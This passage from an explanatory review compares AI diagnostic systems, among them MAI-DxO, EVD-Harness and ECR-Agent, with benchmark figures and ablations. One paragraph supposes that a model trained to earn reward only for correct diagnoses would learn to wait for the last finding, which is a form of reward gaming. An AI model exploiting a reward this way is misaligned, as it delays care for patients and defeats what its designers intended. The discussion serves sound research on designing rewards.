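Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026 and announced them in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the very hard journal cases, according to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and internet search, and 22% without. On records from US emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

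Nori and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they couldn't tell whether success on rare, difficult cases would carry over to everyday illness. The emergency cases address this limitation, and the system's lead on them is smaller but still large. The physicians were again generalists, although specialists or teams would normally handle the hardest cases.

IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the study's data show that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that Microsoft's panel increased the gain. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results. This fits the 2025 finding that o3 alone could already solve most of the cases.

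The news reports disagree about the saving. IT之家 puts the system's cost at a half to a third of the doctors', while 박 gives that fraction relative to existing systems. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show whether patients would do better. Microsoft has arranged a study of the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

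### EVD-Harness: checking the evidence before submitting

Models often answered too early or not at all in MedEVM, the test in which findings arrive one at a time. To address both problems, Feng and colleagues built EVD-Harness, a program that manages the calls to a language model without changing the model.

Before any patient arrives, the harness needs a reference wiki, which a model compiles from published case reports. The researchers excluded reports connected with the test cases. The wiki's most distinctive entries each describe diseases that doctors confuse, the features they share and a finding that separates them. The harness then repeats these steps for each new finding:

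1. The program adds the finding to the patient's record and retrieves wiki pages that match the record and the ten candidate diagnoses.
2. The model reads the whole record, the wiki pages and its own last two actions. It either waits or proposes a diagnosis.
3. If it proposes one, a separate run of the same model, called the witness, explains which findings favour that diagnosis over its rivals. It also notes any missing information that could change the choice, and quotes the patient's record.
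4. The program checks that the quotations are exact and gives the witness one chance to fix them. It submits the diagnosis only if the quotations are exact and the witness accepts it with no gaps left. Otherwise it waits for the next finding.

The quotation check stops the witness from citing a finding the patient doesn't have, but it doesn't test whether a finding separates the candidates. For example, the witness could accurately quote "chest pain" in support of reflux, although embolism also causes it. The program relies on the witness to notice this, and the witness is the same model that proposed the diagnosis.

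The table shows each model's results alone and with the harness. The last column, calculated from the published figures, excludes unanswered cases.

| Model | Correct, all cases | Answered too early | Never answered | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% → 85.3% | 11.3% → 10.9% | 59.8% → 8.4% | 85% → 93% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.2% → 78.0% | 49.6% → 20.4% | 5.3% → 2.9% | 64% → 80% |
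| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% → 75.6% | 50.2% → 14.9% | 2.7% → 2.4% | 63% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9% → 68.4% | 22.3% → 17.8% | 39.3% → 1.3% | 71% → 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% → 62.9% | 36.0% → 14.4% | 16.4% → 6.0% | 61% → 67% |

Most of Claude's 51-point gain came from answering more cases. If it had answered as many cases as it did with the harness, but kept its earlier accuracy of 85% on the cases it answered, it would have scored about 78%, which accounts for roughly 44 of the 51 points. DeepSeek's whole gain came from answering more cases. Kimi and Qwen3.8, which had rarely left a case unanswered, became much more accurate.

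The harness also made the diagnoses more stable. Reordering the same findings changed the outcome in 28.5% to 44.5% of cases without the harness and in 0.9% to 4.5% with it. After a strong misleading finding, the models alone submitted the wrong diagnosis it supported in 27.4% to 66.4% of cases, before the correcting evidence arrived. With the harness, they did so in 6.0% to 15.5%.

### Which part of the harness helps

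Feng and colleagues ran 200 of the cases with parts of the harness removed. Even without the wiki and the witness, the harness differs from the ordinary setup because it shows the model only its last two actions and uses a different response format. The table shows how those changes affect accuracy, separately from the effect of the wiki and the witness.

| Model | Ordinary setup | Harness without either | Witness only | Wiki only | Full harness |
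|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.5% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 86.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61.5% | 60.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59.5% | 57.5% | 63.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 65.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.0% | 46.5% | 50.5% | 58.5% | 63.0% |

Claude's accuracy doubled before the harness gave it any medical knowledge or checked any of its evidence. Hiding its older actions added 9 points, and changing how it gave its answers and how the program handled them added another 28.5. So Claude's poor score in the ordinary setup seems to have come more from the setup than from its medical judgement. The wiki and the witness together then added 11.5 points.

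For the other four models, the new format alone lowered accuracy slightly, and the wiki improved accuracy more than the witness did. The wiki also prevented more early answers. Qwen3.8 answered too early in 52.5% of cases with neither part, 47.0% with only the witness, 19.5% with only the wiki and 15.0% with both. A second look from the same model therefore helped little unless the model also had information about what separates the candidates. Claude was the exception, as the witness alone cut its early answers from 28.5% to 9.0%.

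Some of the wiki's effect on timing doesn't depend on its content. When the researchers gave Qwen3.8 three random pages in place of the relevant ones, its early wrong answers fell from 26.0% to 12.5%, but its accuracy rose by only 1 point. Extra text alone may delay a model's answer.

Another comparison is better evidence that discriminating findings help. Feng and colleagues retrieved pages by matching words, then reorganised the same pages to show which findings the candidate diagnoses shared and which set them apart. Reorganising them raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points in every model. The result fits Ling's finding that models often fail to ask for the facts that would correct their diagnosis.

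The harness can stop a model from choosing reflux before the evidence rules out embolism, but only if embolism is already on the list of candidates.

### ECR-Agent: counting findings that should be there

A model can list all the reasons for a diagnosis and still overlook expected findings that the case lacks. Chen and colleagues, who built MedEinst's pairs of nearly identical cases, designed ECR-Agent to look for these missing findings for each candidate diagnosis.

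The system first has the model read the case twice. In one pass, the model lists five candidate diagnoses as it normally would. In the other, it summarises the case without proposing a diagnosis and marks each finding as present, absent or not mentioned. The system then searches medical databases for the typical findings of each candidate and for findings that distinguish it from the other candidates.

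Next, it works backwards from each candidate to the findings that the patient should have. If one is missing from the summary, the system rereads the case, and if it still can't find it, counts it against the candidate. The score for a candidate *d* is:

S(*d*) = *w*₁ × matching findings − *w*₂ × conflicting findings − *w*₃ × missing findings

The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ set how much each kind counts. A model makes the final choice after reading its original reasoning, the scores, and similar cases the system has already solved.

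The absence of a finding can be strong evidence against a diagnosis, but only if someone has checked for it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of patients with an embolism are breathless and 20% of those with reflux are. If a patient says they aren't breathless, the odds of embolism against reflux fall to a quarter of what they were. If nobody asked, the odds shouldn't change. ECR-Agent separates denied findings from unmentioned ones in its summary, but it can still count an unmentioned finding against a candidate. Its formula also gives every missing finding the same weight, however common it is in the disease. INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program from the 1970s, had a separate number for how common each finding was in a disease.

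In Chen and colleagues' own example, the altered case of the young smoker with chest pain, ECR-Agent correctly changed the diagnosis from a collapsed lung to pulmonary embolism, but two of its reasons were poor. It rightly gave weight to his earlier blood clot, yet wrongly treated the clot as ruling out a collapsed lung. It also counted the lack of a scan showing a collapsed lung against that diagnosis, although the case mentions no scan.

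### Better answers, with help from similar cases

ECR-Agent can learn from solved cases without changing the underlying model. Chen and colleagues ran it on 853 training cases. It had up to three attempts at each case, and GPT-5 gave it feedback when it was wrong. The system stored the successful reasoning and used it to improve its descriptions of each disease. The training and test cases came from separate parts of DDXPlus, a synthetic dataset.

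All the systems in the table use Qwen3-32B. As before, a control is the original case and its twin is the altered version. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| System | Controls solved | Both cases solved | Trap rate | Twins solved, of solved controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% | 29% |
| MDAgent (debate) | 29.7% | 10.3% | 40.3% | 35% |
| DyLAN (debate) | 32.1% | 8.1% | 41.7% | 25% |
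| ECR-Agent, reasoning only | 55.5% | 19.9% | 38.3% | 36% |
| ECR-Agent with stored cases | 69.5% | 24.2% | 33.8% | 35% |

The reasoning steps improved every measure. Adding the stored cases raised the share of solved controls by another 14 points, but ECR-Agent still solved only about a third of their twins. The trap rate fell anyway because ECR-Agent more often gave a diagnosis that was neither the old answer nor the new one, in about 31% of the twins with stored cases compared with 26% without them.

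The stored cases therefore seem to have made the system better at diagnosing this kind of patient, but not at noticing the changed finding. The comparison is imperfect because a system that solves more controls may be adding pairs with harder twins. It is also unclear how ECR-Agent would do on real notes, where it couldn't learn from patients produced by the same program.

These results don't show how much the penalty for missing findings contributed, because Chen and colleagues tested the reasoning steps as a whole, including the separate summary and the database searches. Measuring the penalty's effect would require setting the weight *w*₃ to zero and keeping everything else the same.

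### Why debate did little in the same test

In MDAgent, language models play several roles and debate a case, while DyLAN selects agents by how much each seems to contribute. Both had slightly lower trap rates than the model alone but solved fewer controls and fewer complete pairs.

Chen and colleagues argue that more opinions can obscure the relevant finding, and that agents running on the same model tend towards the same wrong diagnosis. In their view, DyLAN makes this worse by favouring agents that agree with the group.

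A simple vote shows why shared errors matter. If three doctors are each wrong 30% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is wrong about 22% of the time. If a case is so misleading that each doctor has a 60% chance of being wrong, still independently, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong as often as each doctor alone.

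The results support the complaint about noise better than the claim that debate increases bias. Debate didn't raise the trap rate, and when MDAgent solved a control, it also solved the twin 35% of the time, the same rate as the full ECR-Agent. But MDAgent solved far fewer controls than ECR-Agent, and these may have been the clearer cases.

The MedEinst result may not apply to MAI-DxO, although MAI-DxO is also a debate among roles played by one model. In MedEinst, the agents can only argue about a finished case. The MAI-DxO panel can settle an argument by ordering a test, and its roles have different jobs rather than competing opinions. Debate may be more useful for deciding what to find out next than for reinterpreting the same facts. No study has tested this by running the same panel with and without the ability to order tests.

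### Learning when to distrust an answer

A system can also use past cases to predict when a model's diagnosis is likely to be wrong. Feng and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the behaviour of nine language models in MedEVM. They built it on 40% of the cases and tested it on the rest.

The basic version estimated the risk that a diagnosis was wrong from the amount of evidence so far and the probabilities the language model gave its candidates. The fuller version also used how inclined the model was to answer rather than wait, and how much its confidence had just changed. Given a random wrong diagnosis and a random right one, the fuller version assigned the higher risk to the wrong one 87.9% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the basic version.

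The added information helped most with Qwen3-14B, raising the figure from 62.7% to 82.2%, and made no difference for Kimi-K2.5. A hospital could use such a warning to send doubtful diagnoses to a doctor, but the researchers tested only the prediction, not whether acting on it would improve the results.

Another approach is to train the language model itself by rewarding good diagnoses in simulated consultations. If only a correct diagnosis earns points and there is no penalty for waiting, the safest strategy in a test like MedEVM is to wait for the last finding. The reward would therefore need penalties for waiting, like *c* in the earlier stopping rule, and for missing a dangerous disease.

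Such a reward could teach a model to stop sensibly in simulations, but the designer would have to set both figures, and a single penalty for waiting wouldn't suit every patient.

### Calls, delays and missed answers

Running the models costs very little compared with the tests they order, about $0.15 per case for MAI-DxO with o3, according to Nori and colleagues. Delay could matter more in practice. When they made MAI-DxO request one item at a time instead of several together, its accuracy on the 56 newest cases stayed at 83.9% and the estimated cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991. But a patient would have to wait for each result before the next test, and SDBench's cost estimate does not include that wait.

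EVD-Harness needs at least one extra call for every diagnosis the model proposes, and sometimes another to correct a quotation. It mostly shifted answers to the moment when the evidence became sufficient, but late answers also increased slightly for most models. According to the published figures, models answered 9% to 13% of cases after that point with the harness, compared with 4% to 11% without it. Claude still left 8.4% of cases unanswered, or about 88 of the 1,050 patients.

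The witness hurts performance when no more evidence is coming. On DiagnosisArena, a set of multiple-choice cases that give all the information at once, every model scored 2.2 to 7.8 points higher with the wiki alone than with the full harness. If the witness rejects a diagnosis in these cases, the result can be no answer. A doctor could avoid this by showing the rejected diagnosis with the witness's objections instead of discarding it.

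ECR-Agent has to search for evidence and reread the case for up to five candidates, and it needs solved cases to learn from. MedEinst presents the whole case at once, so the test can't show whether the method would cause delay.

Extra calls can improve accuracy on their own, so a fair comparison would give the plain model the same number of calls. Feng and colleagues came close to this on DiagnosisArena by asking each model six times and taking the most common answer. The full harness scored about 2.5 points higher than this vote for Claude, Kimi and DeepSeek, but 1 to 2 points lower for the two Qwen models. With the wiki but no witness, the harness scored 6 to 10 points higher than the vote for four of the models and tied with it for Qwen3-32B.
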